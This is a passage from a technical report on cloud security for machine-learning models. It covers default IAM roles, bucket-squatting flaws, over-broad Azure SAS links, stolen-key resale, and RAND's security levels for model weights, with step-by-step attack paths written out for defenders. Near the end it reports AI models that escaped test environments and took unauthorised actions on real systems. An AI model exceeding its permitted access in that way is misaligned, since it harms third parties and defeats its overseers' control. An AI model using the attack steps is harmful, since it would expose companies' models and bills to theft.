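Customer-supplied accounts also protect better against a hostile model than against a hostile employee. An engineer who deploys a stranger's model can choose a restricted account for it, but a researcher who wants the released weights can start a job without specifying an account, and Vertex AI will use the Custom Code Service Agent. To prevent that, Acme would have to reduce the agent's permissions or keep `production/` in a separate project from the researchers' work. A separate project would also have its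 own tenant project, so a candidate model running under the default identity shouldn't find copies of the released models in its tenant project. If Acme does neither, it should give `aiplatform.customJobs.create` only to people it would trust to read and overwrite every file in the project.

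## Default storage settings in SageMaker and the Vertex AI SDK

Google owned the Vertex AI identities that could read other teams' models. A provider's defaults can create similar problems with roles and buckets that customers own or think they own. Security researchers reported one such case on AWS in 2025 and another on Google Cloud in 2026. In both cases, customers who followed the standard steps left their model storage open to others.

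### SageMaker's quick setup

A team starts using SageMaker by creating a domain, a workspace with its own users and storage. The quick setup creates one with default settings, including an execution role for the domain's notebooks and jobs. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, published in May 2025, reports that this role could list, read and write files in every bucket in the account.

The researchers demonstrated what an imported model could do with that access:

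1. A SageMaker user deploys a model from Hugging Face. The model comes with a Python file, which SageMaker runs when it loads the model.
2. The code runs under the execution role, which may write to every bucket.
3. Some of those buckets hold scripts for Glue, an AWS service that prepares data. The code can therefore change the scripts.
4. When a Glue job next runs, the altered script runs under that job's role and can send its credentials to the attacker.

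The setting `trust_remote_code=False` stops Hugging Face's own library from running code that comes with a model, but it has no effect on SageMaker, which ran the file anyway.

If Acme had used the quick setup in the account that holds `acme-models`, an imported model could have copied or replaced everything in `production/`. Aqua Security was more concerned about the other buckets, because several AWS services keep scripts and templates in them. Glue's default role also had full access to storage, so code running under that role could alter a template that an administrator was about to deploy to create a new administrator role. This depends on a privileged user deploying the template at the right time, so it is less certain than the attack on Glue.

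Ray had the same problem. When Ray sets up a cluster on AWS, it creates a role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`. Ray's source code gave this role AmazonS3FullAccess, AWS's ready-made policy for full access to storage. Acme's `ray-role` needs only read access to `production/`. With Ray's default role, anyone who could submit a job could also have overwritten the weights and every other file in the account's buckets. Aqua's researchers tried to contact Ray's security team but had received no reply when they published.

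### What AWS changed

AWS replied that SageMaker and three other services were "operating as expected", but also that it had resolved the issue by changing the default roles' policies, according to The Hacker News' *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025). Aqua Security reports that AWS limited SageMaker's default role to the buckets that the setup creates, and emailed affected customers telling them to narrow their existing roles.

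The change applies only to new roles, so customers had to act on those emails. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that older roles keep their broad permissions until somebody edits them.

AWS's *Use quick setup for Amazon SageMaker AI*, in the edition for its European cloud, still lists AmazonS3FullAccess among the policies that a new role can receive. SentinelOne doesn't list that policy for the quick-setup role it examined, so the AWS page may be out of date. An administrator can check the role itself to see which policies it has.

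### Access by name

The quick-setup role also has a policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which AWS writes and maintains. Despite its name, it doesn't give full access to storage. It allows a role to read, write and delete files whose path matches one of four patterns:

```
*SageMaker*
*Sagemaker*
*sagemaker*
*aws-glue*
```

The path includes both the bucket's name and the file's name, so the word can be in either. If someone at Acme saves a model as `acme-models/production/sagemaker-fraud.tar.gz`, every role with this policy can read, replace or delete that file unless a Deny prevents it. `notebook-role` has such a Deny, but a role from the quick setup wouldn't. The policy also lets a role read any file tagged `SageMaker=true`, whatever its name, so anyone who can tag a file can make it readable by all these roles.

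The fourth pattern limits what AWS's change achieved. Glue's script buckets have names that start with `aws-glue-assets-`, so the managed policy covers them. According to AWS, the policy last changed in December 2024, before Aqua's report, and AWS services do not remove permissions from managed policies, to avoid breaking customers' existing permissions. Judging by the policy's text, a model imported under a newly created role could still alter Glue scripts. AWS's change protects most of the account's other buckets, including `acme-models` if its files have ordinary names, but apparently not the files that the researchers altered.

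Rules like this are practical because AWS has to write one policy for all its customers without knowing what they call their buckets. But they also make naming a bucket a decision about access, and the person choosing the name may not realise that. AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, tells users who can't create a feature group (a table of inputs for models) to check that the bucket has "sagemaker" in its name. Someone who follows this advice to fix the error may also open the new bucket to every other SageMaker team in the account.

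SentinelOne's researchers tested access to passwords and keys, rather than model files, and showed how a name-based rule can fail to separate teams. The same managed policy lets a role read any stored secret whose name starts with `AmazonSageMaker-` or that has the SageMaker tag. From a notebook in one domain, they couldn't read a secret called `Terraform-APIKey`, but they could read another domain's API key because its name had the right prefix, and database credentials because someone had tagged them.

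### Passing a role to a job

A user who starts a SageMaker job needs the PassRole permission for the role it will run under. In MulVAL's notation:

```
actsAs(P, Role) :-
    mayStartJob(P),
    mayPass(P, Role, sageMaker),
    trusts(Role, sageMaker).
```

Because `mayPass` is separate from `mayStartJob`, an administrator can let researchers train models but only under one chosen role. AmazonSageMakerFullAccess removes this protection by letting its holder pass any role to SageMaker. (For Glue and two other services, the holder can pass only roles with "AmazonSageMaker" in their names.) The `trusts` condition still excludes roles created for an unrelated purpose, but not other execution roles.

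This makes old roles more dangerous. Suppose Acme ran the quick setup in 2024 and again in 2026. The 2024 role can still read every bucket, while the 2026 role can't. A researcher in the new domain can pass the old role to a new job, which can then read `production/`.

Acme would have to narrow or delete the old role, explicitly deny the researcher permission to pass it, or replace the managed policy with one that lists the permitted roles. Adding a policy that allows the researcher to pass one safe role wouldn't help, because the managed policy would still allow all the others.

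In June 2026, AWS released another managed policy, AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess, for the roles that jobs run under. According to AWS, it allows a job to read and write files in every bucket in the role's own account. An administrator who attaches it therefore gives the role much of the access that Aqua's researchers objected to. The same-account limit is still an improvement on AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which has no such limit for ordinary buckets, so its patterns also match buckets in other accounts.

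### An upload to a stranger's bucket

A flaw in the Vertex AI SDK for Python, Google's library for uploading and deploying models, shows why it matters who owns a bucket. The library first copies a model's files to a *staging bucket*, from which Vertex AI collects them. Developers can name this bucket, but if they didn't, the library built the name from the project's ID and the region, such as `acme-ml-vertex-staging-us-central1`.

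The library then created a bucket with that name if none existed. Otherwise, it uploaded the model to the existing bucket without checking who owned that bucket. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so the first person to create a bucket with that name would own it, whatever project they were in.

Unit 42, which published the flaw on 16 June 2026, showed how a stranger with no access to the victim's project could use it:

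1. The stranger creates the bucket in their own project and allows every authenticated Google Cloud identity to read and add files.
2. A developer at the victim company uploads a model without naming a bucket. The library finds the stranger's bucket and puts the model there.
3. The stranger owns the bucket, and so can copy the model or replace it.
4. Vertex AI's service agent reads whatever is in the bucket, because the stranger's policy allows it to.
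5. When the developer deploys the model, the serving container loads the replacement and runs any code inside it.

That code runs as `custom-online-prediction`, the identity that could read other deployed models' files.

To replace the model, an attacker had to overwrite the file before Vertex AI read it. In the researchers' tests, Vertex AI read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and their automatic replacement took 1.4 seconds. Stealing the model didn't require this speed, because the developer had already uploaded the weights to the attacker's bucket.

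The attack worked only if the attacker knew the project's ID, which is often public, and the default bucket did not already exist. Projects that hadn't yet used Vertex AI in the region had no such bucket, so a company trying the service for the first time was the easiest target. The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of anyone using the flaw against real customers.

### The fix, and an earlier flaw of the same kind

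Unit 42 tested versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the newest at the time, and found both vulnerable. It told Google on 5 March 2026. Google made two changes:

- Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket's name, so a stranger could no longer guess it.
- Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belongs to the right owner.

The second change is the more important one, because the upload no longer depends on keeping a name secret.

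Many customers may not know that they need to update. The release notes for the first fix (NewReleases, *pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.144.0*) mention only that bucket names are "less predictable". In June, The Hacker News found no CVE number for the flaw, so a scanner that checks installed software against the CVE catalogue would have missed it. The library also runs on customers' machines, so someone has to update it in every notebook and training pipeline.

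Google had already dealt with a similar flaw that year. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026) describes predictable bucket names in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs, from version 1.21.0 until a fix in 1.133.0. If these are version numbers of the same library, as they appear to be, Google fixed the problem in one part of the library but left it in another for at least seven more releases.

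The technique was not new either. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes vulnerabilities caused by predictable bucket names, which its researchers found in six AWS services, including SageMaker, in February 2024. According to AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.core.helper.session_helper*, SageMaker's library still forms its default bucket name from the region and the account number. A predictable name does no harm if the software also checks who owns the bucket. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* describes this check, in which the request includes the expected owner's account number so that an upload can't go to anyone else's bucket.

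### Would a policy checker have flagged either?

SageMaker's default role granted too much access to customer-owned buckets. A checker could detect this because the role and its policy were both in the customer's account. For example, a tool like Zelkova would have shown that the role could write outside the domain's own bucket.

But someone would have had to ask about a role they hadn't written. Access Analyzer wouldn't have included the role in its list of outside access, because the role and the buckets were in the same account. Simpler scanners look for suspicious text in policies. Aqua's own product, for example, flags policies that apply to all resources and policies with wildcard actions such as `s3:*`. SageMaker's policy allowed named actions on every bucket, so a scanner that looked only for wildcard actions would have missed it.

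Even a correct warning about storage would have understated the danger. To infer that an imported model could take over a Glue job, a checker would also need the fact that Glue runs scripts from a particular bucket. This is the same kind of fact as `loadsCodeFrom`, which links Acme's notebook to its model server.

A checker run on the victim's project would almost certainly have missed the flaw in Google's library, because the flaw could be exploited even if all of the victim's policies were correct. The attacker had deliberately written the policy on their own bucket to let everyone in.

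On AWS, a checker would have had a better chance, because both accounts must allow a request that crosses between them. Acme could check that its roles can write only to its own buckets:

```
mayWrite(Role, Bucket) → owner(Bucket) = account(Role)
```

AmazonSageMakerFullAccess fails this test because a stranger's bucket can have "sagemaker" in its name. The policy that AWS released in June 2026 passes it but would fail a test for excessive access inside the account, so Acme needs to run both tests.

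On Google Cloud, it was better to look in the library's code. Unit 42's researchers found the flaw with the help of a language model, which they directed to code where a user's input or a project's details determined which cloud resource the library used. Acme might also have noticed that its uploads succeeded although its project contained no staging bucket, but few administrators would think to check for that. Naming the staging bucket in every upload would have been easier. This protects even a project with an old version of the library, because the library then doesn't generate a bucket name itself.

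## Microsoft's shared storage link and leaked API keys

A signed link to a storage account is harder to audit than SageMaker's default role. An administrator can read what the role allows, but the cloud provider may keep no record that the link exists. In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a signed link that gave access to far more than the models they wanted to share.

### A link to the whole account

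The researchers had shared image-recognition code on GitHub, in a repository called `robust-models-transfer`. Its instructions gave a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link covered the whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data. This included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people.

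The figure of 38 terabytes comes only from Wiz, as Microsoft (2023) doesn't give an amount. Microsoft adds that the two employees had left the company, and says the link exposed no customer data. Both reports give the same dates for when Wiz reported the link and when Microsoft disabled it. The earlier dates come from Wiz.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The link appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
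| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date becomes 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz reports the link to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables it |
| 18 September 2023 | Public disclosure |

Wiz found the link in June 2023, which Computer Weekly's *38TB Microsoft data leak highlights risks of oversharing* wrongly gives as the date a researcher shared it. The account had been open for almost three years by then. The link did expire once, but someone extended the expiry date by 30 years the next day, presumably because downloads had stopped.

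The link also allowed its holders to overwrite and delete files, and the models were in a format that can contain code. That created a path to other people's machines:

1. Anyone who read the repository had the link.
2. Azure accepted the link for writing as well as reading, so a reader could replace a model with one that contained code.
3. The next person to follow the instructions would download the replacement and load it.
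4. The code would then run with that person's access.

Neither report says that anyone did this. That possibility may be impossible to rule out, because Azure logs the use of such links only if someone turns logging on for that storage account, and its default usage statistics go back just 93 days.

### What the signature covers

Azure calls this kind of link a shared access signature, or SAS. The researchers used an account SAS, which a program signs with the account key, a secret that gives full control of the storage account. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* sets out the calculation, which is roughly:

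```
signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key,
                        account name, permissions, services, resource types,
                        start, expiry, network addresses, protocol, version)
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code, which nobody can compute without the key. The link contains the listed fields and the code. When a request arrives, Azure recomputes the code with its own copy of the key and allows the request if the codes match and the fields permit it. If a holder edits the expiry date, the codes no longer match, so whoever extended Microsoft's link in 2021 must have signed a new one.

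This check does not identify who holds the link. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that a client can make a request with just the link.

A signed link resembles the capability that Hardy proposed, but an account SAS authorises access without identifying a file, because its signed fields don't include a file path. The link may point to one model, but its signature is valid for every other file in the services it covers.

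Suppose Acme keeps some candidate models in Azure and wants an outside testing firm to download one of them. An employee could create either of these links:

| Field | Unsafe link | Safer link |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with | the account key | a temporary key tied to the employee's identity |
| Resource | `ss=b`, `srt=sco`: all file storage in the account | `sr=b`: one file, whose path is part of the signed text |
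| Permissions | `sp=rwdl`: read, write, delete and list | `sp=r`: read |
| Expiry | `se=2051-10-06` | `se=` one hour from now |
| Network addresses | none given, so any | `sip=` the testing firm's range |
| Protocol | none given, so encrypted or not | `spr=https`: encrypted only |

The letter `b` is easy to misread because it means a single file (a "blob") in `sr=b` but Azure's entire Blob Storage service in `ss=b`. The model would download correctly from either link, so the testing firm would have no reason to complain about the unsafe one.

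### Finding and cancelling links

An access-control list for the account wouldn't show either link. Wiz points out that the employee can sign an account SAS on their own computer, so Azure doesn't record an event or store an object that an administrator could look up. The account that Microsoft's researchers used still appeared private. Azure's List Account SAS operation signs a new link with the settings the caller supplies, as the sample in Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* shows, and doesn't list existing links.

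In MulVAL's notation, the missing access would be:

```
mayRead(P, File) :-
    holds(P, Link),
    covers(Link, File),
    unexpired(Link).
```

Acme can't look up `holds`, but it can find out who can read the account key. Any of those people could have created a link to anything in the account. Wiz suggests blocking the operation that reveals the key and then changing the key, which disables every link signed with the old one. After that, an administrator can be fairly confident that no forgotten account links still work.

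Changing the key is also the only way to cancel a single account SAS, and it cancels all the others too. According to Microsoft's *Use stored access policies to delegate access to Azure Storage*, every application that uses the old key then needs the new one. Administrators can cancel some links for one container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket) without changing the key. Microsoft's report on the incident mentions this option, but it does not work for the kind of link its researchers had published.

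Narrower kinds of link are easier to cancel:

| Kind of link | Longest lifetime | How to cancel it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | no limit | change the account key | any holder |
| Service SAS with a stored access policy | set in the policy | delete or edit the policy | any holder |
| User delegation SAS | seven days | revoke the temporary key, or the creator's permissions | any holder |
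| User-bound SAS (preview) | seven days | the same | one named identity |

A stored access policy is a record on the container that sets the permissions and expiry date of shared links. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* explains that a link using a policy carries only the policy's name, and Azure looks up the rest at each request. The guide says changes to a policy take effect immediately, but another Microsoft page says they can take up to 30 seconds. An administrator who finds a policy knows that links may exist, but not who has them. Each container can have only five policies.

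The safer link in Acme's example is a user delegation SAS. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, anyone who holds the link gets only the permissions that the link grants and its creator also has. An employee who can't read `production/` therefore can't create a link that lets someone else read it. If the employee signed the link with the account key instead, their own permissions wouldn't limit what it grants.

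All of these are still bearer credentials except the user-bound SAS, which Microsoft released as a preview in February 2026. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) explains that the creator names one person or program in the link, and that user must also log in. Someone who finds the link in a public repository can't use it.

### A valid key in the wrong hands

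A key to a prediction endpoint works more simply. The gateway looks up the key, finds the customer it belongs to, and checks what that customer may do. Suppose one of Acme's customers accidentally publishes a key in some code, and a stranger uses it to request predictions. Acme's gateway applies its rule correctly and bills the customer. Zelkova could prove that the rule admits only customers' keys, but the rule can't establish that the person sending a key is the person Acme gave it to.

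The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for illegally obtaining access to a language model, usually with stolen cloud credentials (Sysdig, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*). In the case Sysdig described in May 2024, intruders stole credentials from a server running outdated web software and used them to target ten hosted model services. They planned to sell the access while the account's owner paid for it.

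Intruders now have software that checks which stolen keys can be used to call models. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, examined several such programs for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. Two scripts took lists of AWS keys, identified each key's owner, tested its access to models in several regions, and saved the keys that worked. McCloskey could see only part of the code for a larger platform and inferred its purpose from that.

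An AWS key created for unrelated work can therefore be valuable to an attacker if its policy also allows model calls. Acme could explicitly deny those calls for every identity that doesn't need them.

### Resale and cost

In 2026, Unit 42 described what happens to many stolen keys. Sellers put them into "transfer stations", proxy services that offer several companies' models at a fraction of the normal price:

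1. A company's key may call a model, and the provider bills the company for each call.
2. An intruder gets the key from a code repository, a badly protected file share or a developer's infected machine.
3. A transfer station stores the key and sells credits to its own customers.
4. The station forwards those customers' prompts with the stolen key, and the provider accepts them.

One leaked key can thus admit a large number of people who never see it. Many are developers looking for cheap access, according to Unit 42, but they risk getting a weaker model than they paid for, and the seller can read their prompts. The station gives them outputs, not weights, though a competitor could use enough outputs to help train another model. (Stealing a frontier model's weights requires a different kind of access.)

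Sysdig describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign reported in early 2026, as the first LLMjacking operation with a clear marketplace. Its operators also looked for servers with no login, which they could use without a key.

A seller can offer low prices without using stolen keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Poison Claude, a service with nearly 900 active users that instead collected $100 promotional credits from AWS. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, does run on stolen keys.

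The largest reported losses are severe:

| Source | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Sysdig, 2024 | over $100,000 a day |
| Unit 42, 2026 | nearly $1 million before the victim stopped it |
| Google, November 2026 | over $100,000 in one day; up to $1 million in total |
| Okta, 2026 | nearly $1 million, $600,000 in credits, and $25,000 |

The daily figure from Sysdig (2024) matches the one in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as David reports it. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says instead that businesses can run up $100,000 "in minutes", which is probably an exaggeration. The three cases in Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* may overlap with the others, since two companies could easily have described the same million-dollar bill.

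These are also the worst cases, mostly reported by companies that sell protection, and they don't show what a typical victim loses or how many victims there are. CrowdStrike found that 16% of the MITRE ATLAS techniques it observed were for gaining access to models, according to Business Standard (2026). ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, so this isn't a share of all intrusions. Unit 42 warns that victims have little chance of getting their money back.

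### Which callers does each remedy remove?

The usual remedies do different things to the set of people who can use a leaked credential, and some leave that set unchanged.

| Remedy | Callers it removes | Callers who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | those who get the credential after it expires | those who use it sooner |
| Binding to a network | those calling from elsewhere | those who control a machine on that network |
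| Binding to an identity or workload | those who have only the credential | those who can also log in as that identity, or run code in that workload |
| Spending limit | nobody until the limit, then everybody | everybody, up to the limit |
| Secret scanning | nobody until someone cancels the credential | those who use it before then |

Microsoft recommends that signed links expire within an hour. Its researchers' link would then have expired long before Wiz found it, but such a short-lived link is useless in instructions that people will follow for years. Public models belong in a separate storage account that holds nothing private, as Wiz also advises, with read-only access for everyone.

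Short key lifetimes suit programs that can renew their own keys, but they don't stop a fast intruder. Unit 42 has seen transfer stations start using exposed keys within minutes. At $100,000 a day, an hour of use would cost about $4,200, far less than $1 million. An hour may also be enough to copy a model's weights, which the intruder would still have after the key expired.

Binding a key to Acme's own network would stop a transfer station elsewhere from using it. It wouldn't keep out the research notebook, which is on that network, and it would be awkward for customers whose addresses change. Azure's address field accepts only IPv4 addresses, and a link that uses it fails for clients in the same Azure region as the storage.

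Binding a credential to a workload is probably the strongest of these remedies, because a copied credential is then no longer enough to gain access. Unit 42 recommends sending all model traffic through a gateway that verifies each machine's identity. Hostile code inside an approved workload would still get through, as the researcher's model does on Acme's server when it acts as `serving-role`.

Spending limits matter most when the other remedies fail, but many providers set none by default, to avoid interrupting customers' work. An intruder who takes over a privileged developer account can remove the limit, turn off the alerts and create new keys. Acme should therefore not let the accounts that use models change spending limits. CrowdStrike describes attackers who run up a victim's bill on purpose. If all keys shared one limit, these attackers could use up the budget and shut out every legitimate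 user, so Acme should also set a limit for each key.

Microsoft's own secret scanner had found the link in `robust-models-transfer` but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Microsoft has since fixed this and widened the check that it supplies to GitHub, which now covers any SAS token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime. In 2025, Trend Micro described other overly permissive SAS tokens that it had investigated with Microsoft's help. A scan of public code also can't find keys that never appear there, such as those that a malicious software package copies from a developer's machine.

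## Guarding frontier model weights against insiders and intruders

A stolen copy of a model's weights cannot be cancelled the way a leaked key can. The loss is greatest for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief would avoid that expense and pay only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief could also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

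Some people who could steal the weights have valid access to them because they train, test or serve the model. MulVAL or Zelkova would report that this access is intended. The risk then depends on how much one person, or an intruder using that person's account, can do with it.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from attacks on outdated software to bribery, and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They also defined a security level (SL) for each class, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class.

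| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | access only for relevant staff, with a log | – |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | encrypted weights, on servers only | – |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | a few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people | 2 |
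| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | hardware limits on output, hardware-backed isolation | 4 |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

A layer counts as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. Protection against insiders starts at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

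Two of RAND's urgent recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights in a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who may access them. In an attack graph, both remove branches under an OR node. A badly protected extra copy, like the one on Acme's file share, gives an attacker a complete path to the weights however well the company guards the main copy. At SL3, researchers can't make extra copies.

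For SL3, RAND also suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Some experts insisted on a total in the low tens, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

Since then, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to the blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration*. There is little public evidence of which levels companies have reached. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

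### Approval by two people

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period.

This cuts the path from a single account to the weights. An intruder `X` now needs two accounts:

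```
modelAccess(X, Model, read) :-
    controls(X, P),
    controls(X, Q),
    P ≠ Q,
    mayRequest(P, Model),
    mayApprove(Q, Model).
```

The rule does not cover the case where `X` controls only `P` and gives an honest approver a convincing but false reason to approve. Approval protects the weights only if the approver understands the request and feels free to refuse it.

A programmer who can change the code that handles the weights could also make it copy them. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code. At SL3, RAND would require two people to approve every such change. At SL4, it adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight.

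Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, although two-person approval makes theft harder for them too. RAND's SL3 does not exclude these insiders. ASL-3 also excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

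### Interfaces that don't hand over the weights

Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. Under RAND's SL3, even authorised staff would work through interfaces that make copying difficult. For predictions, the interface would accept text and return only the model's output. For fine-tuning, researchers could send inputs and training signals to the model and get back only the results of each calculation. At Acme, the notebook could use a released model without `notebook-role` having permission to read `production/`.

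Somebody has to check what a caller could learn by using such an interface repeatedly. Even a function that returns one weight at a time lets a caller rebuild the model by running it for every weight. According to RAND, an engineer could also extract the weights through an interface that runs the model with any loss function, the formula that scores the model's output during training.

RAND proposes two alternatives for researchers who need more freedom than this. They could run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as very little data can leave it. Or they could work directly with the weights in a room that has no outside connections and that nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device.

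### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A large model takes time to copy, and a developer can lengthen that time by limiting the transfer rate. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second.

A thief may not need to copy the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so if the original uses 16 bits, a compressed copy is a quarter of the size.

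| Limit on outbound data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (250 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 5% of the model's size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example for one SL3 server) | 285 years | 71 years |

The limit slows the last step of a theft over the network, copying the weights out, whichever path the intruder took to reach them. It would even slow the code in Acme's two-step path, which runs under an identity that is allowed to read `production/`. It doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a disk, so RAND also recommends guards and searches for unauthorised devices. At one megabyte a second, the company still has to notice the theft within days.

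RAND's examples also show how easily an allowance can grow too large. For researchers who run their own code, it suggests limiting total output to 1% of the model's size a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests that each researcher could have one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, and an intruder who controlled all 50 would have the compressed copy in five months.

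In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It hoped eventually to lower them enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions.

Legitimate output also counts towards the limit. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At about four bytes per token, all the customers of one installation would share about 400 tokens a second, far too few for a popular service. RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits can work at all without severely harming legitimate use. The limits seem much more practical for a research cluster, where little data needs to leave, than for a server that answers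 customers.

### Hardware-backed isolation

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a server must decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of that server may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor maintains and that other programs on the machine can't read.

RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights:

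- The protected area has defences against physical attacks.
- The key that decrypts the weights never leaves the protected area.
- Only code that the company has audited and signed can run there, and that code returns the model's responses and nothing else.

On such a server, the account `serve` could no longer read Acme's weights from the disk in usable form, and neither could an intruder with root. The researcher's two-step path would also fail, because the code inside the candidate model would be unsigned. But a mistake in the signed code could still leak the weights.

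RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but in mid-2024 the versions for graphics processors were not ready for production use and didn't protect against physical attacks.

### Restricted models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its ability to find security flaws. A few outsiders were reportedly using it on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it:

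1. One member of a private chat group worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor and so already had some access.
2. The group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training.
3. The model answered the group's requests, and the group kept using it.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* dates the access to a few days after the release, not the same day.

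The accounts describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so "leaked" is misleading if it suggests that the weights got out. Limits on access to the weights would have made no difference. The group needed a location it could guess, like the predictable bucket names in Google's library, and a service that didn't check whether this contractor was allowed to use this model. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but nothing in the reported incident supports that.

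A company can also copy much of what a model can do without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The NSA, FBI and CISA have warned that six AI firms based in China did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation uses the prediction endpoint, so two-person approval and encrypted memory don't prevent it. RAND recommends limiting how fast each credential can make requests and looking for suspicious patterns across all users, since a distiller can spread its requests over many accounts.

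In other incidents that year, the intruder was a model. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers. A mistake in the set-up of an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their safeguards against hacking for the tests. An analyst should therefore list a model under test as a principal, with every permission its environment gives it, and assume that it might use any of them.

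The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident from its own security tests on 4 August 2026, according to Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. This time the model had internet access by design, and its safeguards against hacking were again off. Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

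People could direct the same abilities at a developer's network. The incidents don't show what an ordinary customer could get Anthropic's models to do, because the models ran without their usual safeguards. RAND sorted attackers into classes by their resources and skill, and warned that its estimates might change. An attacker in a lower class who can run a capable model without safeguards may now be able to do things that RAND expected only from higher classes.

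### What the law requires

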